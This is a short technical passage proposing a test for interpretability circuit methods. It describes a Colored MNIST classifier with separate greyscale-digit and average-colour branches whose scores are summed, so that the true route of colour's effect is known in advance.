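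A tester could also build a known mechanism into a Colored MNIST classifier. One branch of the network would receive only the greyscale digit and another only the average colour, and the output would be the sum of their scores. Colour could then affect the output only through the colour branch. A circuit method that attributed colour's effect to the digit branch would be wrong, regardless of how an ablation changed accuracy. The separation would also make the method's task easier than in an ordinary network, where the same neurons can carry both colour and shape. Gradually adding connections between the branches would make the test more realistic, but the tester would have to remeasure how much of colour's effect passed through each branch.
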